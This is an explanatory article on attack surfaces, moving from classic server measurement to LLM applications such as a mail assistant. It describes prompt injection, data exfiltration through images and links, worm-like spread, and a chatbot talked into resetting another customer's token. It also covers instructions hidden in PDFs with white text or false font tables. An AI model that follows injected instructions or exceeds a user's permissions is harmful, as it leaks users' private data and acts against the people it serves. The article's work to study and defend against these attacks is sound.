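# Attack surfaces and attack vectors in applications that embed large language models

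## What are an attack surface and an attack vector?

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of resources through which an attacker can send data into it or receive data from it. An attack vector is a specific path or method by which an attacker exploits part of that surface. Engineers at Microsoft and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave the attack surface its modern definition in the 2000s, while working on operating systems and servers. The idea also applies to language-model applications, which send text or other media to a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text) and use its output. Examples include customer-service chatbots and programs that summarise a person's mail. Such an application has the attack surface of any other software, plus whatever the model reads and whatever its output reaches.

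A mail server, for example, accepts network connections, checks passwords, stores messages in files and delivers them to people's mail programs. Its attack surface includes the network ports it listens on, the code that handles what arrives there, and the files that both the server and an outsider can access. If the login code copies the user name into a fixed-size space without checking its length, that mistake is a vulnerability, which Howard, Pincus and Wing define in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* as an error or weakness in design, implementation or operation. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the mistake, here an over-long user name. The payload is the part of the exploit that does the attacker's work once inside, such as a few machine instructions that copy the mail files. The vector is the route the exploit takes, from a connection to the mail port, through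 the login command, to the user-name field.

A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass from a part of the system that anyone can influence to a part that the system treats as reliable. In the mail server, the obvious trust boundary is the password check. Code that runs after the check serves account holders. The faulty login code runs before the check, where anyone can reach it, so the attacker needs no password.

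One vulnerability can have several vectors. Howard and colleagues describe a case from a Microsoft security bulletin of February 2002. The web browser and the mail program Outlook Express both used the same Windows component to display HTML, the markup language of web pages. The component mishandled any embedded object longer than 512 bytes, which allowed code inside the object to run. An attacker could put the object in a web page and wait for a visitor, or email it to a victim, who only had to preview the message for the code to run. Blocking HTML mail would have closed only the email vector, while repairing the component closed both.

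### From a count of Windows features to a definition

Attack surface measurement began with a practical problem at Microsoft. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, recounts that his group wanted to know how much more secure the next version of a product was than the one already on sale, and that the academics he asked had no answer. Counting known bugs was not enough, since the next attack may use a bug that nobody has found. Howard, whose premise in *Attack Surface* is that "most code will eventually fail", counted opportunities for attack instead. He argued that an attacker cannot use a flaw in a feature that does not run by default.

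He went through old vulnerabilities in Windows and listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers had used. These included open sockets (endpoints for network connections), services running with full system privileges, enabled guest accounts and files that anyone could change. Each kind had a weight between 0.1 for a low threat and 1.0 for a severe one, and the weighted count gave a score. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. Adding Microsoft's web server to the older Windows NT 4 raised its score from 316.9 to 597.9, while adding the newer web server to Server 2003 raised its score only to 188.8.

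Howard called each kind of feature on his list an "attack vector". The term more often means the route an attacker takes. In that sense, an open socket is part of the attack surface, and the vector is the way an attacker gets through it.

Howard and two colleagues later extended the list to 20 and compared the scores with experience. The worms Code Red and Nimda had been far more dangerous to Windows NT machines with the web server than to those without it, which was consistent with the scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Howard had built the list from past attacks. The three were uneasy about adding unlike things into a single total. A system with many open sockets and no weak accounts can have the same total as one with many weak accounts and no open sockets, though they need different repairs. They recommended comparing versions of one system, feature by feature, and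 warned against using the total to rank Windows against Linux.

The method still depended on an expert who knew the system and its history. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) replaced the expert's list with a rule based on where data enters or leaves the system. The rule picks out the following resources.

- **Entry points** are methods (functions in the program's code) that receive data from outside.
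- **Exit points** are methods that send data outside. A method that writes to a log file is an example.
- **Channels** are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets.
- **Untrusted data items** are stored data, such as files, cookies or database records, that the system reads or writes and an attacker can also reach.

The attack surface is then the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels and I the set of untrusted data items. A data item counts as untrusted if an outsider's data could get in through it, whatever the item contains, so even a mail server's own configuration files belong to I.

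Entry points can be direct or indirect. A method is a direct entry point if it receives data directly from the environment, which happens when a user or another system calls it and passes it data, when it reads stored data, or when it calls another system and gets a result back. A method is an indirect entry point if it receives that data from another method in the same system. For example, when a web server's login function passes a user name to a function in the authentication module, the login function is a direct entry point and the authentication function is an indirect one. If the authentication function passes the name to a third function, that function is also an indirect entry point, and so on for as far as the data travels. Exit points work the same way in reverse.

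Manadhata and colleagues prove from these definitions that if system A has every resource in B's attack surface and at least one more, then, everything else being equal, the potential attacks on A include all those on B and some others. A "potential attack" in their model is any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the system, so an extra entry point makes at least one more sequence possible. The theorem does not address whether any of these attacks would succeed. In practice, it means that adding features enlarges the attack surface unless the developer removes something. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing found this pattern in three successive versions of a component made by the software company SAP, which scored 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298. In the third version, the developers had restricted a public interface to internal use,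 which lowers the score, but the new features raised it by more.

Practitioners use the term a little more widely. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, also counts users' roles and the sensitivity of the data the application holds.

### Two mail servers compared

A bare count of resources would treat a function that controls the whole machine like one that can barely do anything. Manadhata and his co-authors therefore give each resource a ratio:

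contribution of a resource = damage potential ÷ attacker's effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the resource. It depends on the privilege a method runs with, the protocol of a channel, or the type of a stored item. Effort is the work needed to acquire the access rights the resource requires. The analyst assigns numbers to both and adds up the ratios of damage potential to effort separately for methods, channels and stored data, so a measurement consists of three sums.

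Manadhata, Tan and colleagues tried this in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007) on two open-source servers for IMAP, the protocol mail programs use to read messages kept on a server. The servers were similar in size, at about 33,000 and 34,000 lines of code.

| | Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | Cyrus 2.2.10 | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 522.00 | 383.60 | Cyrus |
| Channels | 2.25 | 3.25 | Courier |
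| Stored data | 72.13 | 66.50 | Cyrus |

The channel score is the easiest to check by hand. Courier opens two network channels, one ordinary and one encrypted, that are open to remote strangers, and a local channel that only an authenticated user of the machine can reach. The researchers gave every channel a damage potential of 1 and set the effort at 1 for the network channels and 4 for the local one. Courier's score is therefore 1/1 + 1/1 + 1/4 = 2.25. Cyrus has one more network channel, where users edit their mail filters, so its score is 3.25.

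The score for stored data is calculated the same way, using files. Every file has a damage potential of 1. The effort is 5 if access requires root (the account with full control of the machine), 4 if it requires Cyrus's special account, 3 if it requires an authenticated user, and 1 if anybody has access. Each file is counted twice, once for the right to read it and once for the right to write to it. Courier has 74 items that require root, 13 that require an authenticated user and 53 that are open to anybody, which gives 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.13. The open files account for 53 of those 72 points, so an administrator trying to lower the score would start with them.

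The terms that the researchers list for Courier's method score add up to 473.67, not the 522.00 they report. Courier's score is higher than Cyrus's with either total, so the ranking doesn't change.

Neither server has the lower score on all three dimensions, and the approach has no rule for combining the scores. Manadhata and colleagues say the choice depends on what most worries the administrator. Cyrus suits an administrator who fears that an intruder will gain higher privileges on the machine, because its method score is lower, or who fears for the mail files, because its data score is lower. Courier suits an administrator who wants as few open channels as possible.

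The size of an attack surface reflects how easily an attacker could use the vulnerabilities that exist and how much harm would follow, not how many vulnerabilities there are. In their formal model, Manadhata and colleagues assume that every method contains an exploitable flaw, since nobody can predict reliably which ones do. They acknowledge that a system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores worse than a system with a single entry point with a ratio of 999, although most people would feel safer with the first. They respond that the measure is only for comparing similar systems, among which such extremes should not occur.

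The weights are subjective, and sometimes they determine which system scores higher. Manadhata and colleagues also measured two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which have nearly the same number of entry and exit points. When they set successive levels of privilege 2 points apart and successive levels of access rights 17 points apart, ProFTPD had the lower method score, 349.7 against 444.6. With gaps of 17 points for privilege and 6 for access rights, ProFTPD had the higher score, 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. Courier, however, has so many more entry and exit points than Cyrus that its method score was higher under almost every choice of weights.

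The definition excludes side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from something like the time a computation takes, without sending data through an entry point or receiving it from an exit point. The counts are also too low, because the researchers had no tool that could trace indirect entry points automatically and found only some of them. In a survey, 20 experienced system administrators mostly supported using methods, channels and data as dimensions, but the researchers had not yet checked any particular score against real attacks. Their evidence is anecdotal, though some of it is fairly good. For example, the Sasser worm used a flaw in an interface that Windows 2000 and Windows XP left open to everybody. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the same interface to local administrators.

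### The parts of a language-model application

For example, a company might connect an assistant to its employees' mailboxes. An employee types "What did the supplier say about delivery?" and the assistant searches the mail, answers and offers to send a reply.

The developer's instructions, often called the system prompt, state what the assistant is for and what it must not do. The application sends them to the model along with the employee's request. Retrieval searches a store of documents, here the mailbox, and gives the model the passages it finds. Memory holds notes from earlier sessions that the application can give the model later. Tools are functions outside the model, such as sending an email or running code, that the application can call at the model's request. The output display is the code that renders the model's text on the employee's screen. The context is everything the application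 gives the model for one response, from the developer's instructions to the results of tools. An application is an agent if the model chooses and calls tools over several steps.

Researchers divide agents into slightly different sets of parts. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, uses instructions, user input, memory retrieval and tools. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) lists five parts, including the model itself and its guardrails (the controls a developer puts around it). It also argues that each gain in capability directly enlarges the attack surface, a trade-off that SAP's developers had already faced in ordinary software.

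The 2007 framework fits these parts fairly well. The code that fetches a message from the mailbox is a direct entry point, because it reads stored data. The code that puts the message into the context is an indirect one. If the model runs on another company's servers, as it often does, the function that receives its answer is also a direct entry point, because the answer comes from another system. The tool that sends email and the output display are exit points. The mailbox is an untrusted data item that any stranger can write to by sending a message, so the attacker's effort is close to the minimum. The damage potential depends largely on what the tools are allowed to do.

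Most entry points of this kind lie outside the conversation between the user and the model. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) puts an agent's surroundings first: web pages, datasets from other organisations, images and video. It adds tools that the agent's owner does not control, because the tools' operator or an intruder can change their output without the owner noticing. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorts 74 papers on attacks by entry point and finds that 17 use retrieved documents and 5 use messages between agents. These counts reflect what researchers study, and real attackers may prefer other entry points.

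An attacker can exploit even the developer's instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), which tested models as detectors of phishing (fraudulent messages that pose as honest ones), concludes that attackers can exploit any feature the instructions favour. If the instructions tell the model to treat a feature as proof that a message is genuine, an attacker who learns or guesses this can include that feature in a phishing message.

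Several of these connections have trust boundaries, and a defense at one may not protect another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides agents into layers, each with its own boundary. In its example, a filter that cleans data returned by tools does not protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker computes from the model's internal workings.

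Some of this newer literature uses "attack surface" only for entry points. *Risky-Bench* defines it as an interface through which an adversary can influence an agent's behaviour. That is enough to test whether an agent misbehaves, but unlike the older definition, it leaves out exit points. An attacker who wants to steal the supplier's prices needs a way to get them out of the system as well as a way in.

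The best-known attack on these applications is prompt injection, in which input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text in the same context. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions as the user's request. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output.

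"Indirect" means something different in "indirect prompt injection" than in "indirect entry point". A hostile email to the mail assistant is an indirect prompt injection, although it comes in through a direct entry point, the code that reads the mailbox. The email then enters the model's context, and if the model follows the instructions in it, the attacker gains some influence over every tool the model can call. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, treats prompt injection as a frequent first step towards the misuse of tools.

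## What changes when an application contains a language model?

In most software, the developer decides which text is a command and which is data. A language model receives both as the same kind of text, so a sentence in a stranger's email can have the effect of a command. Suppose, for example, that the mail assistant described earlier reads incoming messages and their attachments, searches the employee's private mailbox, remembers facts between sessions, displays formatted replies and can send messages.

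### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the employee asks for a summary of today's mail, the application joins the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of the messages into one long sequence of tokens. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Role tags in the sequence mark where the developer's, the user's or a tool's text begins and ends. Model providers train their models to give the developer's text more authority than the user's, and to use a tool's results as information without following commands in them. But the tags are also tokens, which the model has learned to respond to, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

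A model can act on requests in the data it processes even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client and instructed the model never to act on requests in emails. They then asked it for a summary. One email, a friendly note about a team event, included a request to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

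To measure the problem, Zverev and colleagues put the same short task, which they call a probe, in two different places and compare the results. Let g(s, d) be the range of answers a model gives to an instruction s and some data d, with a probability for each answer, and let x be the probe. Then

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how different two such ranges of answers are. In the first term the probe sits in the data, where the model should only process it, and in the second it sits in the instruction, where the model should carry it out. A model that simply glued the instruction and the data together would give the same answers either way and score 0.

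The practical version of the measure looks for a telltale word, because nobody can list every possible answer. In one test item, the model has to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe. The separation score is the share of probes carried out when placed in the instructions that are not carried out when placed in the data. For example, if a model carries out 80 of 100 probes in its instructions, and 60 of those 80 in the data, its score is 20/80, or 0.25 (these numbers are invented). Zverev and colleagues wrote 9,160 such items and found that no model they tested separated instructions from data well. Rewording the instructions or training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. The models were those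 of 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the measure applies to any model.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the tags fail. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five kinds of role tag, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's text. The model's internal representation of the passages depended far more on their style than on the tags around them.

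When Ye and colleagues put text in the style of a user's request inside the tags for a tool's results, the model still registered it mostly as the user's. An email that reads as though the employee had written it could be mistaken for the employee's own request in the same way.

They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier found the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it found the most. That is only a correlation, but another experiment suggests a cause. When they reworded injected text so that it kept its argument but dropped the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

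Models do resist many injections. In one of these experiments, ordinary attempts to hijack an agent through a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models have memorised what common attacks look like, which would explain why they do well on standard tests but fail against new wording. The evidence for this is less direct than that on style, because it comes largely from other groups' results with attackers who adapt.

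### Is it like SQL injection?

SQL injection is an older problem of a similar kind. Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname, and builds each command by pasting whatever the customer typed between two quotation marks. A customer who types a quotation mark ends the surname early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. This can give an attacker the entire database.

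The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database interprets the command before filling in the surname as a value to look up. The surname therefore cannot change what the command does. Zverev and colleagues point out that processors have a comparable protection because they can mark regions of memory as non-executable, so that data stored there never runs as code.

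The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he explains that he named it after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

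David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He accepts that the two attacks look alike, but argues that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a remedy like the parameterised query. That remedy works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so a developer cannot make it handle the email purely as data. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

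David C prefers an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. He therefore thinks developers should concentrate on limiting what a successful attack can do.

"May never" is an unproven forecast. The results of Ye and colleagues support it for the models they examined, but do not show that every possible model must treat style and tags alike. Zverev and colleagues' definition also allows for a model with high separation. Still, a developer choosing a design today has no setting that does for a model what the parameterised query does for a database. David C also recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few had protected themselves. He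 fears that developers are about to repeat this with language models.

### Attacks by people outside the conversation

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attack arrives in text that the application retrieves, so the user becomes the victim and the attacker may never have access to the application. The paper compares processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program, because the text can determine what the application does next.

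Greshake and colleagues describe four ways to deliver such text. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves it where the application will probably find it, such as on a web page or in a code repository. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, and the paper's main example is email. A user can also deliver it unknowingly by copying text from the attacker's website and pasting it into a chatbot. The fourth way is to hide the attack, for instance by using a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

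A stranger can reach the mail assistant by writing to the employee directly, or by planting text in a public document that a colleague later forwards. The employee may also paste malicious text into the assistant. An attachment can hold the first stage of an attack whose second stage is in another message.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrates indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content that the model will read. The paper tests the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications built for the study with GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar could read the page open in the browser, and text on that page could steer the model even when it was invisible to a person. The attacker might not need to script the details, since a model given only a goal could work out some of the steps itself. These demonstrations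 on systems from early 2023 show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work.

Greshake and colleagues list several possible harms besides data theft. If an application can both read and send email, an attack could spread like a computer worm. A hostile message makes the assistant send copies to the employee's contacts, whose assistants do the same. An attacker could also make the assistant unusable, or make it summarise somebody else's message wrongly. A wrong summary can do harm even if the assistant has no tool for sending anything, as long as the employee believes it.

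### An inventory of the mail assistant

The table uses the definitions of entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data items to list what an attacker might use against the assistant, assuming that another company runs the model.

| Kind | Resource | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Function that fetches messages | Anyone who sends an email |
| Entry point | Function that extracts text from attachments | Anyone who sends an email |
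| Entry point | Mailbox search | The employee, and the model on the employee's behalf |
| Entry point | Function that recalls saved facts | The employee and the model |
| Entry point | Box for typing requests | The employee |
| Entry point | Function that receives the model's answers | The company that runs the model, and anyone who influences the answers |
| Exit point | Function that sends messages | The model; the message can go to any address |
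| Exit point | Function that saves facts | The model |
| Exit point | Function that sends the context to the model | The company that runs the model |
| Exit point | Display of formatted replies | The employee, and outside servers if the display loads images from them |
| Channel | Mail connection | Anyone |
| Channel | Employee's session with the assistant | The employee |
| Channel | Connection to the model | The company that runs the model |
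| Channel | Web connection for remote images | Any web server |
| Untrusted data item | Messages in the mailbox | Anyone who sends an email |
| Untrusted data item | Attachments | Anyone who sends an email |
| Untrusted data item | Saved facts | Anyone who influences the model |

The table omits indirect entry points, such as the function that assembles the context. The display is an exit point that is easy to miss because it seems only to show text to the employee. If a reply contains an image stored on an outside server, the display requests the image from that server, and the request can carry information out. The saved facts are also easy to miss because no outsider has permission to open the file that holds them, but an outsider can change them by sending an email that leads the model to save something false.

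### Scoring two versions of the assistant

The open version of the application loads remote images and sends messages without asking, while the guarded version loads no remote images and asks the employee to approve each message. The two can be compared using the ratio of damage potential to effort that Manadhata and colleagues devised. The weights here are illustrative, not measured. Damage runs from 1 to 4. Effort is 1 if sending an email is enough to trigger the function through the model, and 4 if the employee must also agree. The calculation leaves out functions that the model does not call and that work the same way in both versions, such as the box for typing requests.

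| Function | Damage | Effort, open | Score, open | Effort, guarded | Score, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read an attachment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search the mailbox | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Save a fact | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Load a remote image | 3 | 1 | 3 | none | 0 |
| Send a message | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 14 | | 8 |

We assign each channel a damage of 1. We assign an effort of 1 to the mail and image connections, which are open to outsiders, and 4 to the employee's session and the connection to the model. The open version's channels score 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5. The guarded version has no image connection, so its channels score 1.5. The three kinds of stored data score 1 each in both versions, so they total 3 in each.

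The guarded version therefore scores lower on functions and channels and the same on stored data. Different weights would change the size of the gap but probably not its direction. The approval screen is itself a new entry point, but the result would reverse only if the screen added more to the score than the screen and the missing images together removed. The stored data score is unchanged because hostile text gets into the guarded version just as easily, and it can still distort a summary or plant a false fact.

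This calculation departs from the original method, in which effort means the access rights that a resource requires. Those rights allow only a logged-in employee to search the mailbox, save facts, load images in replies or send messages, so each of these functions would have an effort of 4. The open version would score 5 and the guarded version 4.25, and the whole difference would come from the images. Requiring approval before sending would not change the score, because sending already requires a logged-in employee.

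Anyone who influences the model can cause it to use those access rights and any tool it can call. A stranger's email can therefore trigger a mailbox search that the stranger could not request directly. David C suggests assessing the impact of prompt injection as if the attacker had direct access to the tools, which is why the table gives the mailbox search an effort of 1.

Sending an email requires no access rights in any version of the assistant, so the analyst learns almost nothing from measuring effort at the point of entry. The attacker's main work is finding words that the model will follow. Manadhata and colleagues deliberately left out the attacker's skill because they wanted a measure that depends only on the system. As a result, two assistants with the same tools get the same score, even if one uses a model that resists nearly every injection and the other uses a model that resists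 none.

Probability is harder to fit in. Manadhata and colleagues relate their measure to a standard formula for risk, in which each resource contributes

probability that an attack succeeds × (damage potential ÷ effort)

and then set every probability to 1, since they assume a flaw in every function. In ordinary software, an input that exploits a flaw once will usually work again. With a language model, the weakness is known to exist, but each attempt succeeds only some of the time. Suppose that 2% of hostile emails work and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 50 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, that at least one will succeed. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A model that ignores one message may well ignore a near copy, while an attacker who can see what failed may improve the next one. Still, a low rate per message gives little comfort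 when messages cost nothing, and setting the probability to 1 is a reasonable choice for an analyst who wants to be cautious.

Another weakness of the sums, shared by the measurements of ordinary servers, is that they count each resource as if its harm did not depend on the others. Loading remote images adds 3 points to the open version's score, but an assistant with no private data would have little to leak through those images.

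### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker can trick such an agent into fetching the data and sending it away.

In the older vocabulary, the untrusted content needs an entry point, the outside communication needs an exit point, and the private data is the asset, or what an attacker wants to steal. The formal definition of an attack surface accounts for assets only through damage potential. Willison's version lists the asset alongside the entry and exit points. Theft requires all three, so removing any one of them prevents it.

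The open version of the mail assistant has all three elements, because strangers can write to the mailbox, the mailbox is full of private material, and the assistant can send mail. The guarded version loads no images and cannot send mail without approval, but Willison also counts a link for the user to click as a way to send data out, because the link's address can contain stolen data. If the guarded version still displays links, it has all three elements and a path for theft remains, even though its score for functions improved, falling from 14 to 8.

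Willison reports that vendors fixed almost all of the cases he had collected, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This fix is less dependable when users connect tools from several makers, because no single vendor controls the combination. One tool might read private files while another fetches web pages. Together they provide access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, even though neither tool has all three on its own.

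He also writes that there is a "very good chance" that a model will follow an instruction planted in a web page. Ye and colleagues found low success rates for ordinary injections, which suggests that his estimate is now too high for simple attempts. Those low rates do not weaken the test much, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

The test covers little besides data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out could still give the employee a false summary or, if it had a tool for it, delete messages. Several harms that Greshake and colleagues describe require only untrusted content and a person who trusts the result.

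### Treating the model as a threat actor

A different approach is to start from the model and consider what it can reach. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security company NCC Group, describes three positions a model can have in an application. It is an asset if someone might steal it or use up its computing power. It is a control if the developer relies on it to enforce a rule. It is also a potential threat actor, security analysts' term for a person or group that might attack the system. nccdavid recommends treating the model as a potential threat actor and denying it anything the developer would deny an attacker, especially when it handles untrusted data.

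*LLMs in Applications*, by the security consultancy Include Security, shows why a model makes a poor security control. In its hypothetical example, a support chatbot can reset the security token on a customer's account, and its instructions permit customers to reset only their own. When a customer named Eve asks it to reset Bob's token, it refuses. She then claims that Bob asked for the reset, and it complies. The application knows that Eve is logged in but leaves the decision to the model. Include Security concludes that users can potentially read or do anything the model can. That rule is too narrow for the mail assistant because it covers only the user, and the people who send email to the employee matter at least as much.

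NCC Group's rule, applied strictly, would forbid the mail assistant. No company would let a stranger search an employee's mailbox, so under the rule a model that reads a stranger's email should not be able to search the mailbox either. But the assistant is useful mainly because it can do both. nccdavid accepts that fully isolated models have limited use, and suggests dividing the work between a model that reads untrusted text and another that can take actions.

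This approach also finds exits that might look harmless in an inventory of functions. The NCC Group analysis describes an application that shows its users only one of two fixed answers. An attacker who can ask many questions may still recover the developer's hidden instructions, because each answer reveals a little information. The answers can be unreliable, so the attacker has to repeat questions to be confident of the result. If a secret is short enough to recover this way, it would be a mistake to rate the display's damage potential near zero.

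### Seven layers and four time spans

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* defines its seven layers by what each part of an agent accepts without verification. The right-hand column of the table adds an example for the mail assistant.

| Layer | What it trusts | Example in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | Someone altered the model before the company obtained it |
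| Cognitive | The model's own reasoning | A false premise leads to a harmful plan |
| Memory | Stored and retrieved material | A saved fact gives the wrong address for a supplier |
| Tool execution | The results of tools | A fetched email contains instructions |
| Coordination | Messages from other agents | A calendar agent passes on a hostile request |
| Ecosystem | Installed tools and packages | An add-on for reading attachments is malicious |
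| Governance | The logs | The log does not show which email led to a sent message |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* also ranks the parties whose instructions an agent should follow. The developer comes first, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment, which includes every incoming email. According to the survey, attacks on the tool layer work because agents treat text from the environment as though it came from a higher-ranked party, which the survey calls "principal trust inversion". Measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest how this happens, since the model internally represents text that sounds like the user's as the user's own.

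The survey's most useful addition is to sort attacks by the time between planting the hostile material and the harm it does. Both may happen in a single response or session, or the material may stay in memory until a later session. Some attacks have no link to sessions at all, such as a flaw trained into the model that a particular phrase triggers. An email that makes the assistant forward a contract does its harm at once, but one that makes it save a false bank account number may do harm months later, when the employee asks where to send a payment. By then the email may be gone, and neither session on its own looks suspicious. A developer could use the inventory or the three-part test to identify the saved facts or the email as a risk, but not to decide how long to keep the records needed to trace the payment back.

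There is little research on slow attacks against the coordination, ecosystem and governance layers. The survey sorts 116 papers into a grid by layer and time span, with some papers in more than one cell, and these attacks account for 9 of the 144 placements. One author assigned all the papers without a second person checking, and the survey claims accuracy only to within one paper per cell, but errors of that size would not close the gap. The survey's further claim that these neglected attacks are the most severe is based on judgement.

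The survey also offers a proof that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions that the defence has access only to its own layer's data and that the attack appears only in the other layer's data. Attacks on the mail assistant often violate the second assumption. The email with the false account number arrives through the tool layer as ordinary text before it becomes a saved fact, so a check on incoming mail could catch it. If that check misses it, the developer needs another check where the assistant saves facts.

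## How can a document carry instructions that people do not see?

Document files such as PDFs, web pages and emails can contain text that reaches the model but never appears on the page. The program that displays a file and the program that extracts its text use different parts of it, so an attacker can put instructions in a part that only the extractor uses.

Suppose a supplier emails an employee a quotation as a PDF, and the employee asks an AI mail assistant to summarise it. The visible text gives a price and a delivery time of six weeks. The file also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to recommend the offer.

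### From the file to the context

A PDF page is mostly a list of drawing commands. To draw text, the commands set a font, size, colour and position, then give a series of character codes. The font supplies a shape for each code. If the text is white on a white page, the PDF viewer still draws it, but people cannot see it.

A text extractor has to turn the same codes into letters without using the shapes. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes the steps. The extractor first looks for a table in the font that gives the Unicode character for each code (Unicode is the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems). If there is no table, it guesses the characters from the names of the shapes. If there are no names either, it treats the code itself as a Unicode number. The white line goes through the same steps as the rest of the page and comes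 out as ordinary text.

Most of the evidence of concealment disappears when the text is extracted. The drawing commands set the text's colour and size, but the extractor usually returns only the characters. Some extractors use position to put the words in reading order and then discard it, so a line placed beyond the edge of the page looks like any other in the output. A PDF can also group content into layers that can be switched off, and an extractor that ignores this setting mixes text from the hidden layers with the rest. If the font's table maps shapes to the wrong characters, the extracted text keeps no record of the shapes that the reader saw.

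The application then splits the text into passages and adds them to the context with the employee's request. The model receives the white line and the black lines as the same kind of tokens. A filter at this stage can judge only the wording, and Murray (2025) points out in *PhantomLint* that wording cannot distinguish a hidden instruction from a visible one. For example, a paper about prompt injection, such as Murray's own, quotes many such instructions openly.

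Keeping display and extraction separate has good uses, including search, copying and software that reads pages aloud. Scanning software, for example, places the words it recognises over the picture of the page as invisible text so that people can search them. An application that deleted all invisible text would lose the whole text of many scans.

### Where the text can hide

The counts in the table come from Liu and Ming, who tested 25 ways of making a PDF page's extracted text differ from what the page displays. They ran the tests on ten programs that both display PDFs and extract their text, and on six pipelines that produce text for other software. The rows without counts follow from how the formats work.

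| Hiding place | Which extraction methods pass the text on |
|---|---|
| PDF text in the background colour, or drawn without ink | 9 of 10 programs, all 6 pipelines |
| PDF text too small to read | All 10 programs, 4 of 6 pipelines |
| PDF text beyond the edge of the page | 3 of 10 programs, most pipelines |
| Switched-off PDF layer | 6 of 10 programs, 5 of 6 pipelines |
| False character table in a PDF font | 7 of 10 programs, all 6 pipelines |
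| Replacement text meant for screen readers | 5 of 10 programs, no pipelines |
| PDF metadata and comments | Only those that read these fields |
| HTML text hidden by style rules | Raw HTML and simple converters; browsers in part |
| HTML comments | Raw HTML |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Most text extraction, but not text recognition from an image |

A false character table is harder to deal with than white text because it leaves no hidden text to remove. In one of Liu and Ming's examples, a character code draws the letter R on the page, but the table maps that code to A, so the model receives a different letter from the one the reader sees. A PDF can also store visible words in a different order from the one on the page. If a price list stores all its products before all its prices, an extractor that follows the stored order may separate each product from its price.

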